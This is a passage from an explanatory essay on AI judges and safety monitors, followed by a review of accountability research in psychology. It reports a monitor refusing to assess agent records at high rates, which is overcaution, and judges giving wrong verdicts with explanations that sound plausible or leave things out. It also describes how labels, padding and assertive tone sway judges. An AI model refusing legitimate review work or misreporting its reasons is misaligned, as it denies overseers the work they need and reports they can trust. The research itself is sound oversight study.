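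| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 | 0 | 73 | 89 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 74 | 90 |

About four in five verdicts changed after the reveal under the baseline and criterion-guided protocols. Evidence locking cut that share to between 5% and 22%. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the judges without evidence locking had anchored on the labels.

Their other results make that conclusion doubtful. With the baseline protocol, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B each chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were true or flipped. The labels alone therefore cannot explain why 76% and 82% of verdicts changed after the reveal. The second request may have caused the changes, since a judge told that its information was wrong may treat its verdict as wrong too. The paper does not report which way the verdicts changed.

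A comparison with the blind condition gives firmer evidence. Without labels, the criterion-guided judges called a tie on 71% to 84% of pairs. The tie rate fell to between 8% and 22% with true labels and was about as low with flipped labels. Under both sets of labels, most of the lost ties became preferences for the first summary. These judges therefore responded much more to the presence of labels than to which summary had which label. The locked judges hardly reacted to labels. Gemma-2-9B called a tie on 94% of pairs without labels and on 92% or 93% with true, flipped or placebo labels.

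The explanation measurements are harder to interpret. When flipped labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanation still differed from the blind one by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). The scale is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5, which is implausibly low for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. Any change to a prompt also changes the explanation, and the experiment did not include a harmless rewording for comparison.

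### Padding and a confident tone

Tapwal and colleagues also changed the style of one summary, padding it with redundant text in one test and making its tone more assertive without altering the facts in another. The criterion-guided judges were the most easily swayed. Padding moved 9% to 14% of their verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 4% to 11% for the baseline and at most 2% with evidence locking. The assertive tone moved 8% to 14% of the criterion-guided judges' verdicts, and the figures for the baseline and evidence locking were the same as for padding.

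Between 48% and 70% of the criterion-guided judges' explanations also reflected the padding, for example by treating length as detail, compared with 30% to 55% for the baseline and 15% to 26% with locking. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency lead a judge to reward an assertive tone. A completeness criterion could similarly lead a judge to reward length, because a padded summary looks more complete.

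It is less clear that reasoning through the criteria did any harm. The paper describes criterion-guided judging as notes and scores followed by a verdict, but the printed template puts the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes or scores. If the judges followed it, they never wrote out an assessment of each criterion before deciding, and the only important difference from the baseline was an instruction that named four criteria. In that case, the experiment shows that naming criteria can make a judge easier to sway, but it provides little evidence about judges that write their reasons before the verdict.

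The printed template for evidence locking still contains the document, both summaries and their labels, with an instruction to score from the notes alone. In the stricter version that Singh describes, the second call never receives the original texts. Telling a judge to ignore a label is a weaker safeguard than leaving the label out of the prompt. Locking also added quotations, separate scores and extra steps, any of which could have produced some of the benefit.

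The study covers only summaries, and it reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The gaps between locking and the other protocols are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. The smaller gap between the criterion-guided and baseline judges is less certain, because the two judges' ranges of verdicts moved by padding and tone overlap.

### What a tie would mean for a monitor

A judge that calls a tie on nine pairs in ten gives few preferences that a label could reverse. Most of the ties on these pairs were correct, so it was good that evidence locking preserved them. But a judge that called every pair a tie would have looked even more resistant to labels. An experimenter would need pairs in which one summary is clearly better to tell whether a judge is accurate or just calls ties too often. Tapwal and colleagues compared language-model summaries with extracted ones, and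 the language-model summaries won nearly every time, but they do not break those results down by protocol.

A cue can also turn a tie into a preference. Under flipped labels, the locked Gemma-2-9B preferred one summary in only 77 of 1,000 pairs. After the reveal, about 220 of its verdicts (22%) changed. At least about 143 of those must have started as ties, so locking did not keep ties from changing.

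A monitor usually has to flag a case or let it pass, so the operator needs a rule for cases where its locked notes support both verdicts equally. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 replies, of which 100 are bad, and can't decide on a tenth of each kind. Passing the undecided cases lets through 10 bad replies, and flagging them adds 990 false alarms. Sending them to people means 1,000 extra reviews to find the 10 bad ones. Evidence locking might still be worthwhile, but its resistance to labels isn't enough to show that. The operator would have to compare recall with and without locking, at the same false alarm rate and with the misleading cues present.

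The scores could tie as well, since four scores from 0 to 5 add up to one of only 21 totals.

### Neutral notes and a separate verdict

In the two-call form of evidence locking, the second call receives only the first call's notes n, so the verdict follows P(v | n). A misleading label can affect the verdict only through those notes, so this form does not rely on an instruction to ignore the label.

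Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this design on long records of an AI agent that handled a user's bank transfers. The first call acts as a neutral "log parser" and lists relevant facts in a ledger, such as whom the user wanted to pay and where the money went. It makes no accusation. The second call applies safety rules to the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The comparison monitor read the whole record and scored it in one go. The researchers tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, and measured the gap between the average scores for bad and harmless records:

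suspicion gap = average score of bad records − average score of harmless records

A monitor that is suspicious of everything, or of nothing, has a gap near zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one-call monitor's gap shrank as the records grew and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most of the four types of violation. Every model improved at checking whether the agent had respected an explicit restriction, such as which budget to spend from, but the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex checks.

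The neutral request to extract facts from a log also avoided unexpected refusals. For one type of violation, the one-call monitor often refused to assess the record, apparently because it took the task as a request to help with the wrongdoing. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused at least 80% of the time at every length. But the extracted notes were sometimes so neutral that the second call did not recognise the violation and gave a low score. For example, notes can accurately list payments that each look ordinary without showing why they are suspicious together.

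Part of the gain may come from better instructions. The researchers wrote a separate note-taking prompt for each type of violation, while the one-call monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour. An operator who doesn't know what to look for can't tailor the notes this way. A gap between averages also doesn't directly measure recall at a 1% false alarm rate, and a five-point score has few possible thresholds.

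A related design called extract-then-evaluate uses one call to select suspicious excerpts and another to score only those excerpts. In tests on AI agents that sometimes sabotaged their work, it did better in most settings, but not all, than monitors that scored the record directly.

Neither design guarantees unbiased notes. If the first call's input includes "Reviewed by a chemist" and its notes record that an expert approved the advice, the notes pass the cue on as evidence. Removing such lines before the first call would be safer, if the operator can identify them.

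### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as the test on security flaws in code showed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models also chose the second response. o3 compared the lengths with the limit and noted the missing name, while o3-mini praised the second response's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking whether the heading was true.

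The heading may really have led o3-mini to its verdict, in which case the explanation was not a rationalisation but a correct report of the reason for a poor judgment. The distinction matters for predicting later errors, because a judge that relies on the heading will fail when the heading is false. An experimenter can test for this reliance by changing the heading and leaving the advertisements alone. If the verdict stays the same, something else produced it, and the explanation doesn't help predict when the judge will fail.

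The researchers split human experts' explanations into separate points and asked 19 models for their five main reasons. Another model matched the two lists, counting each reason at most once. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. Some models with similar accuracy differed widely in how many points they matched, and o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer than o3. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a valid reason that the experts did not mention gets no credit.

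Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of points from the human reasons that a judge recovered fell from 25% to 21%, while the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so a correct verdict with worthless reasons received no reward. The share of points recovered rose to 37%, although on creative writing it was only about one percentage point higher than the untrained judge's. Verdicts also improved over verdict-only training, with average accuracy on two other benchmarks rising from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

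*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges found errors planted in answers. On hard cases, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons identified the actual error ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%. Another model scored the reasons. It agreed with a human annotator on 92% of a sample, and whenever they disagreed, the model had rejected reasons that the annotator accepted.

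The useful figure for someone who has to act on the explanation is the share of all cases with both a right verdict and a sound reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 89.7% of the hard cases and gave a sound reason for 85.7% of those verdicts, so it had both in 76.9% of the cases. GPT-4o-mini gave sound reasons for 75% of its correct verdicts, but it was right so rarely that it had both in only 20.3% of cases.

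A correct flag with a wrong reason can mislead a human reviewer into clearing a bad case. If a monitor flags the fever syrup reply because it "fails to recommend seeing a doctor", the reviewer may find that reason trivial and approve a double dose. So a reviewer who rejects the reason still has to check the reply.

Wrong verdicts pose the opposite danger, because their explanations tend to support them. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), judges explained their reasoning before choosing between two responses. People then read the explanations without seeing the responses or the original request. When a judge's verdict was wrong, the readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right one from 2%. "Wrong" here means that the verdict differed from a human annotator's preference, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. The readers also had to work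 out which verdict each explanation supported, not whether the explanation was true, and a reviewer who could see the responses might have noticed more errors.

Explanations for wrong verdicts left out more than explanations for correct ones. By an automatic comparison of the texts, reasons for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39% of what human annotators had written, while reasons for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23%. Omissions are hard to notice in an explanation that reads well. A reviewer who examined the reply first and noted its problems could compare the monitor's reasons with those notes, but would lose much of the time the explanation was meant to save.

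## When people who expect to justify a judgment think harder

People also write reasons to fit verdicts they reached in some other way. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1980s and found that expecting to justify a judgment can change the judgment itself or only how people defend it. People tend to think harder if they learn before looking at the evidence that they will have to explain themselves, and if they can't guess what their audience wants to hear. Otherwise they often agree with the audience or defend what they have already said.

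### First impressions of a criminal case

In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read the same evidence from a criminal case in different orders and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The order shouldn't change a careful reader's judgment, but people who didn't expect to explain their judgments gave more weight to the evidence they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect.

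Participants who learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment showed no primacy effect. They also remembered more of the evidence, as Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability*. Participants who learned this after reading, but before judging, relied on first impressions as much as people who didn't expect to justify their judgment.

Accountability must have changed how people read the evidence, because only early notice helped. If it had merely made people more guarded about what they reported, late notice should have worked just as well, since both groups knew about the questions by the time they gave a judgment.

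Removing a primacy effect makes judgments more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task with answers they could check. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire, predicted the same people's answers to other items, and said how confident they were. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident than the rest. (Someone who feels 90% sure of each prediction but gets only 70% of them right is overconfident by 20 points.) Again, people who learned they would have to justify their predictions only after seeing the 16 answers did no better than people who never expected to.

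### Conforming, self-criticism and bolstering

People can also satisfy an audience without thinking harder, for example by agreeing with it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested when people do this. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Some knew nothing about this person's views, some expected a liberal and some expected a conservative.

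Half of each group wrote down their thoughts on an issue before marking their position on a scale, and the other half marked their position first. These two orders resemble reasons-first and verdict-first instructions for a monitor. Everyone who would have a discussion knew about it before they wrote or marked anything.

Two coders rated the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and considered nothing else got a 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person got a 3. A 5 required explaining to some extent how such considerations fit together, such as by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes and only when guilt is certain. The table gives the average complexity and position, with 7 being the most liberal position.

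| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote their thoughts first and knew their partner's views conformed to those views. Their positions were 0.69 points more liberal than the anonymous group's when they expected a liberal partner, and 0.43 points less liberal when they expected a conservative one. Most participants were liberal, which probably limited the second shift.

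People who wrote first and did not know the partner's views had no obvious position to adopt. They wrote the most complex thoughts of any group, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections from more than one side. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism. This group scored only half a point higher on the scale than the anonymous group, but the published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

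Expecting a discussion had the opposite effect on people who marked their position before writing their thoughts. Their thoughts were simpler than those of the anonymous group, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right, a pattern called defensive bolstering. It required both committing to a position first and expecting a discussion, because anonymous participants wrote equally complex thoughts in either order.

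People who marked their position before writing down their thoughts hardly moved towards their partner's view. The researchers had expected conformity to be a mental shortcut, which would have made it appear in either order. Those who wrote first with a liberal partner in mind listed more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than the anonymous group, and their positions also became more liberal. This shift was smaller, but still present, after adjusting for the thoughts they listed. So at least part of the partner's influence came through their reasoning, much as a misleading cue can influence a monitor's reasons before the monitor gives its verdict.

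These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that more complex thinking made anyone more accurate. Tetlock and Kim's results suggest that more complex thinking can improve accuracy. They also suggest that accountability does more than make a task more important. Tetlock and colleagues note that making a judgment task more important has increased overconfidence, while accountability has reduced it. Accountable participants in the 1989 experiment were more nervous than the anonymous group (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but also liked the experiment more.

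Bolstering can do harm when the earlier commitment was a mistake. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors.

### The conditions for better thinking

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

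Telling people they will have to justify their judgment before they form an opinion is a stricter condition than telling them before they announce one. In the criminal case, the people who got late notice had not yet told anyone their judgment, but they had already formed an impression while reading. Once people have committed themselves publicly, they also have a position to defend.

Not knowing an audience's views forces people to consider several possible objections, but Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that people usually answer to managers or voters whose views they know. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to favour information their audience would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

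Audiences also differ in what they reward. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that intelligence analysts who are judged mainly on whether their customers are satisfied may support politicians' mistaken views. Such analysts might think very hard about what will please their customers.

The audience's knowledge matters because an uninformed listener may accept any explanation that sounds plausible. If a claims adjuster knows that her supervisor can't tell a good damage estimate from a bad one, she has little reason to check her own for mistakes before submitting it.

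Whether people cooperate with a demand for reasons depends partly on whether they see it as legitimate. Someone who finds it insulting or intrusive may put their effort into resisting it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that small changes in wording can turn a polite request ("We ask that you explain") into what sounds like an order ("you will be required to explain"). Two experiments on accountability can therefore put people in very different situations.

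The review's conclusions rest on a fairly small body of work. Frink and Klimoski searched the literature in 1998 and found that about half of it came from five researchers and their colleagues, according to Hall (2015). In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the kind that helps takes patience to design. He added that it also requires people to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they previously said or did.

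Thinking harder can also backfire, as it did when accountable people in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment gave more weight to irrelevant details.

### Answering for the method or for the result

People may have to answer for how they reached a judgment, whatever the result (process accountability), or only for whether they got it right (outcome accountability). A 2007 directive for US intelligence agencies relied mostly on process accountability, telling analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

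Laboratory experiments support Lerner and Tetlock's preference for process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes and found that process accountability improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out to be true. In their view, outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well without showing them how. It may also cause enough stress to make thinking more rigid, whereas people who answer for their method know they are safe if they can defend it.

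The advantage depends on the task. Patil and colleagues cite a 2011 study by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga in which outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks where they had to judge a combination of features as a whole.

Patil and colleagues also see two flaws in the laboratory comparisons. Participants who answered for their process usually did not know what the evaluators considered a good process, so they had to find a method they could defend to anyone. Employees normally know the official procedure and can follow it, even if it is bad. The experiments may also have treated the process and outcome groups differently. People in the process condition typically expected an interview about their methods, which suggests that someone values their thinking, while some people in the outcome condition were offered only a bonus for good results.

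Organisations have trouble both with holding people accountable for results and with holding them accountable for process. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance to make growth look steady. Process rules can become rituals that satisfy superiors without improving accuracy.

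*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two systems over a much longer period. For ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. They all first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which included guidelines such as looking up how often similar events had happened before.

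The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups. They scored the outcome group only on accuracy and the process group on good practice. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of the volunteers' written justifications. They scored the hybrid group equally on accuracy and good practice.

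The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for a completely wrong one:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − result)²

The sum covers every possible answer to the question, and the result is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and so a 25% chance of not happening, and it happens, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.

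The table gives the score of each group's average forecast and how often reading one of the group's justifications led another forecaster to revise a forecast.

| Answerable for | Brier score | Readings that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The people held accountable for their reasoning wrote the most persuasive justifications but made the least accurate forecasts. Whichever group wrote the justification, about 85% of readers' revisions improved their forecasts, and the average improvement was about the same. But a reader who used persuasiveness to decide whose forecasts to trust would have chosen the least accurate group.

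The difference in accuracy between the process and outcome groups was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. For individual forecasters it was smaller, and it was statistically significant with the Brier score but not with a second measure of error. The two groups' individual forecasts were about equally accurate on questions that appeared early in the tournament, but the outcome group's were more accurate on later ones. Most of the laboratory experiments lasted an hour, which would have been too short to detect a difference that developed this slowly.

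Feedback may explain much of the change. The outcome group received an accuracy score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group found out what had happened but did not get a breakdown of their accuracy scores until the tournament ended. The outcome group therefore had better information to learn from as well as a different incentive.

The process group also knew more about its audience than laboratory participants usually do. Its members had studied the guidelines, knew that their raters had too, and received examples of highly rated justifications. The tournament is therefore closer to a test of justifying yourself to an audience whose preferences you know, so it doesn't refute the laboratory findings about audiences whose preferences are unknown. It does show that asking people to justify their method can fail to improve accuracy even when the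 method is good. Forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in all three groups, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. Unaccountable forecasters had a Brier score of 0.411, while a group accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. The researchers caution that the two groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters had no training, although in a separate comparison training did not significantly change the accuracy of a group's average forecast. The unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, and the study does not separate the effect of feedback from that of accountability.

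### People who supervise automated aids

A person who reviews a monitor's flags is judging a machine's output, which people tend to trust too much. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and it causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's advice even though better information contradicts it.

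*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

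The aid still helped students respond correctly to more events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7, but it made them much worse at catching the events it missed. A reviewer who relies on a monitor could similarly become less likely to notice the bad replies it lets through.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who did not have to answer for anything. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience should care about accuracy, although the participants were answering for results, which is closer to outcome accountability.

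In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountability apparently helped students avoid following the aid's extra mistakes.

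In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in a flight simulation, and their performance did not change significantly. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Airline pilots answer for their decisions every day, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may add little to the pressure they already feel.

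Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to improve it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which people chose job applicants with help from an AI tool. Telling them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did help, and gave them something to check. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to someone else. The people choosing applicants had the obligation, but reminding them of it gave them nobody in particular whose questions they had to prepare for.

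## How expected justification makes people cautious or biased

In Tetlock and Boettger's 1989 experiment, accountability led students to think harder, which made irrelevant details distort their predictions more. This happened even though the experiment met most of the conditions under which accountability improves judgment. The students learned before reading any evidence that researchers would interview them on tape about how people form impressions of others, and they didn't know what the interviewers thought.

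### Irrelevant details and a sound inference

The experiment was about the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken a conclusion that good evidence supports. Earlier studies had found that people predict high grades for a student who studies 31 hours a week and low grades for one who studies 3. When the description also mentioned how many plants the student kept, people's predictions moved towards the average.

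Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student named Robert, and told them to answer 3.0 if they had no useful information. Some participants learned that Robert studied 3 hours a week, and the rest that he studied 31. Some learned nothing else, and others also read irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of the students in a pretest had rated each of these details as worthless for the prediction. Two further groups read extra evidence that either supported or contradicted what the study hours suggested. Half the participants expected the interview, and the rest knew that nobody could trace their answers to them.

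The same students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as the neutral answer. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the neutral answer in each task.

| Information | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
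| With irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With contradictory evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details moved the unaccountable students' grade predictions just under halfway back to the average, and the accountable students' predictions more than four fifths of the way. As a result, the accountable students predicted nearly the same grades for Robert whether he studied 3 hours or 31.

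This seems to have happened because the accountable students used everything they were given, not because they were cautious. A prediction near the average is easy to defend, so cautious students would have made milder predictions whatever they read, but the accountable students made more extreme ones when they had supporting evidence. One student thought Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another thought his cheerfulness showed that he was superficial. Accountable students also wrote more complex thoughts than the others when they had extra details, but not when they knew only the study hours.

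In signal detection terms, this looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of threshold, because the predictions for the hard-working Robert and the idle one moved closer together. The published test statistics imply that individual grade predictions varied by about 0.24 points around their group's average. If that spread was similar in every group, the average predictions for the two Roberts, when their descriptions included irrelevant details, differed by about 2.6 times the spread among unaccountable students and 0.9 times among accountable ones. These figures measure how well the predictions reflected study time. They can't measure accuracy, because Robert had no real grades to check.

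Tetlock and Boettger also offer a more charitable explanation. People seldom mention irrelevant details, so the students could reasonably assume that the researchers thought the details mattered and would ask about them. If so, the effect should disappear when the extra facts are too remote for anyone to connect with grades, such as storms on Jupiter.

### Choices that are easy to defend

People who have to explain a choice may look for the option they can best defend, which isn't always the best option. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson studied this in 1989 using the attraction effect. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. A shop can make the expensive camera more popular by adding a third that costs as much but takes slightly worse pictures. Hardly anyone would buy the third camera, but it gives the shopper a reason to choose the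 expensive one, which is clearly better for the same price. Simonson found that the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

Different audiences find different arguments good. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like 12 advertisements. Accountability led research and account staff to give the data more weight and creative staff to give them less. Each group moved towards the style of judgment that its department favours. Accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

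Leaving things as they are is often the easiest choice to defend, since people tend to be blamed more for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. In 1994, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to judge a drug that would help many patients but harm some. People were more willing to accept the drug if it was already on the market than if they had to approve it, and accountability widened this difference when approval would create victims. Tetlock and Mellers cite the experiment as evidence that accountability can make people averse to risk.

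Someone who rejects a new drug on evidence of harm that wouldn't lead them to withdraw an old one is using a lower threshold for the new drug. This caution prevents some harm but also keeps useful drugs from patients, and it doesn't require knowing any better which drugs are dangerous.

### Auditors looking for fraud

Auditors check companies' accounts for fraud, which most companies have not committed. In *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, Hoffman and Patton (1997) examined how accountability affects dilution and the level of suspicion. Irrelevant details diluted the auditors' judgments of fraud risk whether or not the auditors were accountable. Accountability did not affect dilution in the auditors as it had in Tetlock and Boettger's students.

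Accountable auditors rated the risk of fraud higher. The study's title calls this "conservatism", in the sense that a conservative auditor would rather suspect an honest company than miss a dishonest one. In the evidence prompt for AI monitors, the same word meant avoiding false alarms.

Accountability only lowered the auditors' threshold, unless it raised the ratings more for dishonest companies than for honest ones. A lower threshold is the simplest explanation, but Hoffman and Patton's result is about the level of the ratings, not how often auditors were right about known frauds, so d' and c can't be calculated from it.

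Other studies of auditors conflict on whether accountability affects dilution. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews this research and reports that a second 1997 study, by Glover, also found that accountability made no difference, although time pressure reduced dilution. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) found that accountability affected how often dilution occurred and how large it was. One possible reason for the earlier results is that superiors routinely review auditors' work, so even auditors in a group without accountability may judge a case as if they will have to defend it.

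Dilution is a particular problem in fraud detection because a dishonest company can supply the irrelevant details. Eilifsen and colleagues point out that fraudsters are likely to offer favourable information, which can lower an auditor's estimate of fraud risk even if it is irrelevant. They found that dilution shrank when auditors worked with frequencies (such as 5 companies in 100) instead of probabilities (such as 5%). It shrank most for favourable details, but some dilution remained.

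An auditor can become more suspicious in general and still underestimate the risk of fraud at a company whose managers make a good impression. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* found that auditors who liked a client's managers thought fraud less likely. Accountability changed this effect only among experienced auditors.

### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

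Auditors probably lean towards suspicion because they expect more blame for missing a fraud than for an unnecessary check. A short calculation shows how expected blame can set a threshold. Suppose a person believes there is a probability q that a case is bad, and expects an amount of blame M for a miss and F for a false alarm. The expected blame is then

- for flagging the case: (1 − q) × F
- for letting it pass: q × M

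Flagging brings less expected blame when

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm bring equal blame, the person should flag anything more likely than not to be bad. If a miss brings nine times as much blame, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%. Tetlock and Mellers give an extreme example from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Vice President Dick Cheney allegedly held that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. A 1% threshold implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

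In the formula, blame changes only the threshold and does not make q more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about forecasters who try to tell which countries are developing nuclear weapons. Unless accountability changes what information the forecasters get or how they process it, it can only change their mix of misses and false alarms.

Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of September 11, 2001 (a miss), and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have (a false alarm). Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), analysts learn from such episodes "don't make the last mistake", which changes the error they try to avoid but doesn't improve their long-run accuracy.

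This account fits the other findings. Auditors expect blame for missed frauds and become quicker to suspect fraud, while people who approve drugs expect blame for the victims of a harmful one and become slower to approve. Which choice seems cautious depends on which error people expect to answer for. However, the account of the agencies rests on theory and history rather than measured rates of misses and false alarms before and after each scandal.

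Blame could also reduce sensitivity. Tetlock and Mellers warn that if analysts see a new threshold as political fashion, they may stop thinking carefully, because conforming is the best way to get ahead. They recommend that managers state which errors they will tolerate for each kind of event. A manager might accept dozens of false alarms to avoid missing one rare catastrophe, but weigh misses and false alarms equally for more common events.

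### Writing reasons before a verdict

Some researchers have studied the effect of writing reasons itself. In a 1992 study by the accounting researcher Robert Ashton, people who had to justify their judgments in writing judged more consistently. Consistency can improve detection even if people learn nothing new about the cases. Suppose bad and harmless cases differ by D on average, the evidence varies with a standard deviation of s₁, and the person's own inconsistency adds random variation of s₂. Then

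d' = D / √(s₁² + s₂²)

If D is 2 and both standard deviations are 1, d' is 1.41. Removing the inconsistency would raise d' to 2, but only if the person becomes more consistent in using evidence that matters.

*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) reports experiments comparing Chinese judges who wrote their reasons before their verdict with judges who gave their verdict first. The judges read about a poor man who hit another man while rushing his wife, who was about to give birth, to hospital on a motorcycle. The injured man lost a large amount of income. The law required full compensation, but judges might award less out of sympathy for the driver. All the judges gave both a verdict and reasons, on separate pages that they had to complete in a set order. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 (65%) awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 (32%)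 who gave their verdict first.

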